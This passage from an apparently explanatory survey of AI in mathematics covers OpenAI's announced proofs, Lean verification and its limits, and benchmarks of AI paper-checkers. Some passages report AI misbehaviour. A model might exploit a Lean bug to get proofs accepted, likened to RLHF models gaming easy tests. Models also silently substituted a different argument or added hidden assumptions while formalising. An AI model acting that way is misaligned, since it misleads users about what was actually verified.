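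Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing that skill. Kolda thinks this kind of judgement will remain the mathematician's job. In her experience, human collaborators argue about whether a question is the right one, which models don't do. She may be right, but these scores aren't evidence for that, because every system had to answer the question it was given.

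The rules also exclude conversation, which is how most researchers use a model. In conversation, a mathematician can ask for a definition, object to a step or request a smaller case, and may get something useful from a proof that fails. ProofCouncil's rejected attempt at Guth's problem made real progress beyond the existing literature, and UCLA's attempt at problem 8 contained ideas that an expert might have turned into a proof, but neither counted towards the score. But a long conversation also gives the model many chances to pick up what the user hopes is true and fit its answers to that, which could not happen in First Proof.

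## OpenAI's releases of solved open problems

First Proof counted every problem, including those that no system solved. A company chooses which solved problems to announce, so readers see the successes and usually can't tell how many attempts failed. OpenAI has made several such announcements, and one of the first went badly.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that solved them. The Erdős website listed the problems as open because Thomas Bloom, who runs it, did not know of those papers. Weil later deleted the post. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an article about a later result, describes the backlash against OpenAI.

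GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and the mistake was presenting its results as new mathematics. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, the 80-year-old problem in eWeek's headline, so sceptics could easily have drawn too strong a lesson from the earlier episode.

### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten math problems that had each been open for at least ten years. The solutions were produced by an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the company posted a 249-page manuscript and a Lean proof of every result, with no step left unproven.

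One result concerns triangles in coloured networks. Draw a line between every pair of n points and give each line one of k colours. If n is large enough, some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. With two colours, six points are enough. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than Cᵏ for any constant C, which resolves one of Erdős's problems.

In another result, the model constructed a group that is not sofic. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite list can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. More exactly, for any finite set of the group's elements and any ε > 0, one can match each element to a shuffle of the same list of n items, for some n. Combining two elements must agree with doing their shuffles in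 turn, except on at most εn items, and the shuffles for different elements must differ on at least (1 − ε)n items.

Within days, specialists complained about missing credit for earlier work. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof about packing balls in high dimensions relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, without crediting them. Miller considers this research misconduct. The key step in the sofic result combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, still found the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

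OpenAI first announced that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper but the company's publicity exaggerated. OpenAI had overstated how new the work was, as it had with the Erdős problems. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can't show where the ideas came from.

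The mathematics has held up well so far. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in a main result. They had taken part in the review project that produced the assessments. The assessments varied in depth, and a reviewer of the eighth result, an inequality about the volume of convex bodies, asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check.

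One objection was the reviewer's mistake. A formula in the paper on quantum games used a bar over a letter to mark the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to use the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the original. Even a careful reviewer can therefore reject correct work, especially when working from a converted file.

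Later research is probably better evidence that the results are correct than favourable reviews are. OpenAI's model had proved a limit on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate the closest point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. In n dimensions, even getting within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance is hard. The mathematician Song then proved the same for n^(1/8−ε), a much larger factor. If Song's theorem is right and uses the same assumptions, OpenAI's follows from it, even if the original proof is flawed. Another mathematician, Zhou, used some help from GPT-5.6 Sol to find a separate counterexample to a conjecture that OpenAI's model had disproved.

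None of this shows how often the model succeeds. In a passage quoted by Human Progress, OpenAI called the results "a selection of ten". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that the company had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve. The announcement would have been the same whether the ten solutions came from 20 attempts or 2,000.

### The release of 6 October

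Two months later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, all from an internal model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

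*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) is the most useful outside summary of the releases. By its count, OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin part of this strip, and that part narrows as the imaginary part grows. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules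 out a quarter of the strip.

It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the error is at most roughly 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10⁴⁰. The new bound is much weaker, but specialists had not expected anyone to prove it separately from the full hypothesis.

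Another paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was impossible for whole-number solutions, but the usual way of extending the result to fractions required a definition that nobody could find, and the new proof doesn't need it.

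Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the zeta result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

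Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems and was much less pleased. After a quick look, he found that the papers varied wildly in quality, and he expected checking and digesting them to take months. He also objected that OpenAI named no authors, did not submit the papers to journals and had used up open problems that give mathematicians shared long-term goals. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but refused to stop the tests because it considers them important for developing its tools.

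Wilton's complaints do not affect whether the theorems are true. Other mathematicians who admired the results shared some of these complaints. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had learned many new facts and that the end goal must always be human understanding.

### What 372 out of 4,000 means

This time OpenAI reported that the model had attempted approximately 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model produced a publishable result for 372 of them, or about 9%. If 63% of those results are full solutions, it fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

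Solving 6% of these research problems is an extraordinary mathematical achievement. Specialists had failed to solve them, some for decades, and a mathematician who solved two or three of the best-known ones would be famous. But the figure could also mislead someone into thinking that the model gets 94% of questions in general wrong. A model's success rate depends heavily on which questions it is given, which is why GPT-6 Astra's rates differ so much between the first two rows of this table.

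| System | Problems | Posed | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | First Proof, October | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model | October release, any published result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's internal model | October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

First Proof's problems had known solutions, while those in FrontierMath Erdős were open. Leech and colleagues also contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rates most likely differ because OpenAI chose the two sets of problems differently, but nobody outside the company can check this.

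A researcher's everyday questions are mostly far easier than these problems, so the model would get many more than 9% of them right. But the researcher may not have access to the same model or as much computing time. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. It never succeeded, and Wu then learned that OpenAI's internal model had proved that the group does not have it. Wu's failed attempts were accurate evidence about the version Wu was using, but little evidence of what AI could do.

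Counting the failures also raises the cost of each success. OpenAI posed nearly 11 problems for every one with a published result. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking rather than three. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result cost $100 to $1,000. Including the failures would raise that to about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for an important theorem.

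The most important missing information for a user is what the model wrote when it failed. It may have reported that it could not solve the problem, or it may have produced a wrong proof that someone at OpenAI later rejected. Suppose for simplicity that all 372 published results are right. The table shows what share of the model's proofs would then be right, depending on how often its failures ended in a convincing but wrong proof.

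| Failures that ended in a convincing proof | Wrong proofs | Share of all convincing proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 91% |
| 10% | 363 | 51% |
| 50% | 1,814 | 17% |

OpenAI could publish the same 372 results in all three cases, but a user who received every proof would find the model excellent in the first and dangerous in the last. The internal model may be much better at admitting failure than ChatGPT was in First Proof's June round. Readers can't tell from what OpenAI released, because it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all of them successes. A random sample of 100 failed attempts would show how often the model admits failure.

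OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers (0.4%) within a day, but this low rate doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI had already chosen which papers to publish. Wilton complained that the company had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The figure of 4,000 gives some indication of how often they failed, but it doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed on.

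### What a formal proof settles

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper. The other two papers used a construction from that paper. The proof about equations in fractions has a similar weakness, since it relies on two other new papers from the same release. Mathematicians normally build on results that others have had time to test, but the model built on its own results before anyone outside OpenAI had seen them.

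Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, which would very probably have exposed the error. Another 14 papers needed repairs in the first few days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, explains how to read such proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. The first thing to ask is whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. He gives a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which in Lean reads almost exactly like the real one:

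for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to the statement. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. It is more dangerous for the formal statement to be easier to prove than the real theorem, because Lean may then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

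Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the October release that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard guesses that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

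The statements are harder to compare in some subjects than in others. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library, which experts have checked, so a specialist can read it in minutes. By contrast, the company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the important ones.

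He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that a proof of it exists. This is quite a good argument, though it sounds circular. The classification is a complete list, so if one of the groups on it were defined wrongly, the theorem would probably be false and no proof could exist. The argument would not work for a theorem that becomes easier to prove when a definition is wrong.

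Somebody also has to run the code to check a formal proof. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory running it. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Lean itself can have bugs, though this is a smaller worry. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, which include the version OpenAI used for its August proofs. An ordinary proof is very unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident, but a model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts might learn to exploit one, much as the models in the RLHF experiment learned to pass easy tests.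 Rerunning a proof in the corrected version would show whether it relied on this particular bug.

Buzzard has no reason to think the October proofs will fail any of his tests, but by mid-November nobody had systematically carried out those tests. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI and want much more mathematics in Lean, but they fear that formalising everything as fast as possible would do lasting damage.

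### The printed argument and the checked one

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have accepted a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1.

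They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The statement is therefore true, but the user's argument was still wrong. A user who thought Lean had confirmed their own proof would have missed the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and the company published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ.

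One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first m derivatives of a function φ that solves Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function of two variables and N is a derivative in a fixed direction. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions those terms have a finite sum, so the paper's bound needs m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean proof uses m + 5, which leaves |k|⁻⁴ and an easier sum.

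So the paper states a stronger bound than the one Lean checked. F is smooth, with as many derivatives as needed, so the difference probably doesn't matter for the main theorem, and Lean has checked its own proof of that theorem anyway. The difference is larger for a bound on the fluid's pressure, which has both a different form and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues say the printed proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong.

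They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out a specialist comparing a particular paper with its Lean code. GPT-6 Astra itself found the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes after they told it which lemma worried them.

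The gap matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true or to reuse a lemma, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether it is true. Anyone who cites the four-derivative bound relies on the printed argument alone.

Printed arguments by these models contain mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker, OSVerify, examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. All the main conclusions still held after revision. This suggests that the 17 October papers that OpenAI withdrew or repaired in the first few days are not the only ones with mistakes, and that a paper's main theorem is much more reliable than any one line of its proof.

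Requiring the Lean proof to follow the paper can expose such mistakes. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper unconnected with OpenAI's releases, describes an example in unusual detail. Its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise almost the whole paper, which took eight days of continuous work. On the second day, the attempt revealed gaps in two of the arguments. Several independent AI reviews had missed these gaps, and the model repaired them. But when the author compared the resulting Lean code with the manuscript on 9 August, two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that were not in the paper. The model had proved a slightly different theorem, and Lean had correctly accepted it. Removing the assumptions took another day.

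## Models as checkers of other people's papers

Researchers also use models to look for mistakes in human-written papers. In November 2026 Casey Handmer, the founder of the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He described an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000 and more thorough checks on "thousands more". He added that the errors were in highly cited work and that most were still uncorrected.

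*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), a reply by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, welcomes the goal but argues that many of the reported errors are Claude's own. Durrett reproduces an analysis by Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, who went through a few of the entries on papers he knew.

### 50,269 papers screened, 659 examined

The audit's website describes a light screening of 50,269 papers. Claude looked for retractions, text shared with other papers, the stock phrases of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), leftover chatbot replies and forgotten notes such as "TODO". It found very little wrong. These checks could not have revealed a wrong equation or an unsupported conclusion.

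According to Durrett, the 872 errors come from a much smaller group of 659 papers. Claude examined the 200 most-cited papers in detail and added another 459 papers in a later pass.

Dividing the 872 entries by a number of papers does not give an error rate for astrophysics. Someone who read only the announcement might divide by 50,000 and conclude that fewer than 2% of astrophysics papers contain a major error, but that total includes tens of thousands of papers that nobody searched for such errors. Dividing by 659 gives 1.3 major errors per paper, but this assumes every entry is correct and generalises from some of the most famous papers in the field.

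### Two entries on the list

The first entry concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues that compares simulated galaxies with real ones. Galaxies with more stars tend to have gas that is richer in elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals. In the past, galaxies of the same mass had gas that was poorer in metals. The paper reports that the simulations agree with this change.

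Astronomers usually estimate a distant galaxy's metal content from the relative brightness of certain lines in its spectrum, using a formula called a calibration. Different calibrations give different answers. Claude objected that the agreement between the simulation and the observations depended on mixing calibrations for galaxies at different distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one calibration gives 8.9 for a nearby galaxy and another gives 8.4 for a distant one of the same mass. The change appears to be 0.5, but if the second calibration always gives values 0.2 lower than the first, the real change is 0.3. A simulation that predicts 0.5 would then match the observations only because the calibrations were mixed.

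A referee could reasonably raise this. Torrey thinks the paper's description of the simulations as matching observations was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He found Claude's corrected version of the claim barely readable. It also relied too heavily on a single calibration, PP04, which the field generally avoids doing because each calibration is uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the audit lists as critical of the original claim, so he knew the case against it well.

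Durrett also discusses the fourth entry, on a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues about simulating exploding stars. A galaxy simulation is too coarse to follow an explosion in detail, so the method divides the explosion's momentum among neighbouring parcels of gas. The pushes in opposite directions should cancel when seen from the star. In the entry, Claude states that boosting each neighbour separately breaks the exact conservation of momentum that Hopkins and colleagues claim.

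If there were just two parcels, on opposite sides of the star, with pushes of +10 and −10, the pushes would add up to zero. If the method then multiplied the first by 3 and the second by 5, they would become +30 and −50, and the gas would gain a momentum of −20 with no physical source.

The arithmetic is simple, so the dispute has to be about the paper. One question is whether the method can give two neighbours different boosts. Someone who knows the method can answer this from its equations, or by running it on a lopsided example and adding up the pushes. The other question is whether the claim of exact conservation covers the boosted pushes or only the way the method shares out the momentum beforehand. Answering that takes a careful reading of the text.

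Whether "agreement" was too generous a word in the first paper depends on how uncertain the calibrations are and how close a match astronomers normally expect, so a calculation of this kind can't settle it. An outsider can't easily check such a criticism, and a model can produce one for almost any paper, because nearly every method in an observational science involves a compromise that somebody has criticised in print.

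### What precision and recall would mean here

The precision of the audit is the share of the 872 entries that are real errors. We can't estimate it from Torrey's verdicts, because he looked at only a few entries and didn't choose them at random. Durrett's statement that "a lot" of the entries are AI errors may well be right, but it is also only an impression. If specialists judged a random sample of 100 entries, they would know the precision to within about ten percentage points. At an hour per entry, this would take two and a half working weeks, compared with about 22 for the whole list.

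Claude's recall is the number of real errors it reported divided by the total number in the 659 papers. Experts could judge every entry on its list and still not know the recall, because they would not know how many errors Claude had missed. To measure recall, researchers need papers with known errors, either ones that someone has corrected or ones that the researchers planted.

Very high recall is compatible with very low precision. Suppose that a paper has e real errors on average, and that a model finds a share r of them and raises f false alarms per paper. Its precision is then

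re / (re + f).

If a checker catches 99% of errors and raises one false alarm per paper, 80% of its flags are correct when papers contain four errors each, but only 9% are correct when one paper in ten contains an error. The same checker can therefore be very useful on rough drafts but exhausting to use on good papers. Many experts have already read the most-cited papers in astrophysics, so these may contain fewer undiscovered errors, although any that remain matter more.

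### Measured rates since 2025

In the first tests, models were poor at finding errors in papers. SPOT, a benchmark from May 2025, tested them on errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers or that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for criticising published research. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. The 6.1% figure is probably somewhat too low, because a model that found a real error nobody had reported would get no credit for it. In November 2025 a second benchmark, FLAWS, planted errors in papers. GPT-5 found 39.1% of them within ten guesses.

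A month later, *To Err Is Human* (2025) reported much better precision for a checker built on GPT-5. Experts examined 316 mistakes it had reported in published papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The researchers then ran the checker on 2,500 papers from leading machine learning venues, where it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If its precision was the same there, about 3.9 of those per paper would be real.

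Better models can't fully explain the rise from 6% to 83%. The GPT-5 checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, and its developers deliberately left out novelty, significance and clarity. The experts could also confirm a mistake that nobody had noticed. The first entry on the astrophysics list, on how well simulations match observations, is much closer to the kind of criticism the developers left out.

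Recall has risen quickly since. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) planted errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30% of such errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Results in medicine seem similar. In *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, Гоменюк (2026) reports that models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies and gives a result of 99% for Opus 5.5, the model that Handmer used.

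The belief that models overlook most mistakes is therefore more than a year out of date, at least for errors of a known type. But the 99% in the policy papers applies to papers with one planted error each. It does not show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5.

### Planted errors in astrophysics papers

The test closest to Handmer's audit is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. The errors were misquoted sources, inconsistent numbers, faulty equations and more general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the text. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on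 a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units make no sense.

The table gives the share of planted errors that some of the twelve systems found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report, while the detailed instructions ran to nearly a thousand lines.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
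| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

The results depended heavily on the choice of model. When Gemini was given the short prompt and reported no serious problems with a paper, that was almost no evidence that the paper was correct.

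The instructions mattered nearly as much. With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors when given the short prompt, less than half of what it found with the detailed instructions. It read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran Python scripts to recalculate the paper's numbers when given the detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found 68.9% with a more concise version, so the instructions don't need to be a thousand lines long.

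Even with the detailed instructions, Claude Code never opened a cited paper, although it could have, and it missed nearly three-quarters of the false citations. Skepthical, a harness that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to fetch each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and it did much better. Using Skepthical made no significant difference for machine learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature well.

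The researchers also ran the systems on unaltered copies to count false alarms. In astrophysics, less than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two small open-weight reviewers that found almost nothing. This may not contradict Durrett, because the test excluded much of what he and Torrey object to. Before anyone judged the flags, a model dropped those that were open to interpretation, which would probably have included Torrey's dispute over the word "agreement".

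Mathematical flags were much less reliable than the rest. Among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general flags. The entry about momentum conservation is a mathematical flag. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the test and may do better, but these error rates are a good reason to work through such an entry before announcing it.

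Zubeldia and colleagues relied mostly on models to decide which flags were right, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, including those Skepthical had raised. Skepthical's true false-alarm rate in astrophysics may therefore be higher than the reported 2.8%.

### Checking proofs step by step

A specialist who checks every flag can make good use of an imperfect checker. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, in a calculation that had seemed doubtful for some time.

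Five is a small sample, and a checker with a precision of only 55% would get all five right about one time in 20. The result also does not show how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. But Castillo-Ramirez had to examine only five passages, and knew enough to judge each one.

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a harness for Claude Code that checks the proofs in statistics papers and is meant to make such flags easier to trust. One agent translates a theorem and each step of its proof into Lean. A second compares the translation with the paper, and a third tries to prove the steps in the paper's order and is not allowed to switch to a different argument. If a step fails, another agent looks for a counterexample. A problem goes into the report only after a separate review.

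She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers whose authors had later issued corrections. They gave it the uncorrected versions and blocked its access to the internet. In all three, it found the published error at the step named in the correction.

One of the errors concerned a running score that measures the evidence that one forecaster is better than another. The score works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and if the forecaster is not better, its average should never exceed 1. The paper claimed that this holds whatever rule the researcher uses to decide when to stop. KAPPA found a counterexample with a single coin toss. The gambler bets at time 2 on the outcome at time 4, but the outcome at time 3 is always the same as the one at time 4, so it reveals whether the bet will win. The gambler stops immediately with 1 if the bet will lose, and otherwise waits and gets 3/2. The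 average is (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4, so the claim is false. A reader who doubts the flag can check this in a minute, but no check that short could settle whether the simulated galaxies agree with the real ones.

KAPPA also found nine problems that were not in the corrections, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were minor, such as a missing condition that matters only for a variable that is always zero. Two were theorems that are false as stated, though neither affects its paper's main result. An accurate count of confirmed errors can therefore make a paper look much worse than it is.

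The reviews inside KAPPA caught model errors that would otherwise have looked like errors in the paper. In one case, the first agent misread a definition and chose the wrong range for a variable, which made a correct step appear false. The reviewing agent rejected the draft for a "manufactured counterexample". Without that review, the model's error would have been attributed to the paper, which is what Durrett complained about in the astrophysics list.

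KAPPA also treats unclear wording separately from errors. In a short practice paper that She and Wang wrote for it, a lemma states that p(1 − p)/n is positive for every p in "the unit interval". This is false if the interval includes 0 and 1 and true if it doesn't, and the paper does not specify which. KAPPA flagged the wording for clarification instead of reporting an error. If the paper on exploding stars is ambiguous about which pushes it conserves exactly, a request for clarification would be the fair verdict there too.

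For comparison, She and Wang gave the three published papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once running as an agent with Lean and once in an ordinary chat without tools. The papers contain 23 results in total.

| | Correctly classified | Fully proved in Lean as the paper states them | Resting on a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAPPA | 23 | 15 | 0 |
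| Opus 5.5 with Lean | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 in a chat | 21 | 0 | 13 |

The chat did well, getting 21 of 23 verdicts right from a single reading. But it lacked evidence, so a user who didn't already know the answers could not have told which two were wrong. KAPPA's verdicts come with files that a computer can check again. The checks took two to three hours per paper and cost between $36 and $65, much less than a specialist's time would cost.

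These results don't measure KAPPA's recall on ordinary statistics papers, because She and Wang picked papers that had known errors and used mathematics mostly covered by Lean's library. Two of the three corrections appeared before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen them, though there is no mention of a correction in any of the transcripts. KAPPA checks only whether a proof establishes its theorem. Lean can't help with the methodological judgement of whether the theorem's assumptions suit real data.

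### Models as referees

Journals and conferences ask referees to find mistakes, judge whether a paper is interesting, and suggest how to improve it. The AAAI-26 conference added one AI review, labelled as such, to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had judged exceptionally good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

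In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls the new result a limited demonstration that AI can help authors improve papers, and thinks an accountable editor should still decide what to publish. Human reviews often take a long time. Turner's own paper on AI in peer review had been stuck in review for more than six months, partly because a reviewer had stopped responding.

A review can be thoughtful and useful but still miss an error, so good ratings from editors do not show that a model has checked the paper. A review can also point to the right place without explaining what is wrong. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), six models reviewed papers with flawed figures. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed part of the figure in 75.5% of its reviews but correctly explained what was wrong in only 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct explanations most often, in 15.3% of its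 reviews. GPT-5.4 would score well on a benchmark that counted every mention as a detection, but an author would rarely learn from its reviews what to correct.

In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers planted five wrong numbers in papers and had three Claude models review them. The reviews often quoted the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. Haiku's and Sonnet's scores dropped by less than the roughly four or five points by which two reviews of the same unchanged paper usually differ. Opus's score dropped by only about a point more than its own reviews normally vary.

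The researchers' count of quoted errors includes those in a review's summary, where a model might repeat a wrong number without recognizing it as wrong. The quotations may therefore be weaker evidence that the models can detect errors than the researchers think. Either way, an AI system that keeps revising a paper until a model reviewer's score goes up would have little reason to correct the paper's numbers.

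## Model answers compared with expert answers

Researchers also ask models what a field has established, which papers to read and what to try next. They would otherwise usually ask a colleague, and even mediocre advice from a model may be better than what they could get elsewhere. Testing this requires putting the same questions to models and experts and grading both sets of answers, which few studies have done.

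### Sixty-seven questions about superconductivity

The best-known test of language models' advice in physics concerns cuprates, a family of copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, very warm for a superconductor. Physicists have published thousands of papers on them since 1986 but still disagree about how the effect works. A student entering the field would benefit from an adviser who has read everything and favours no theory.

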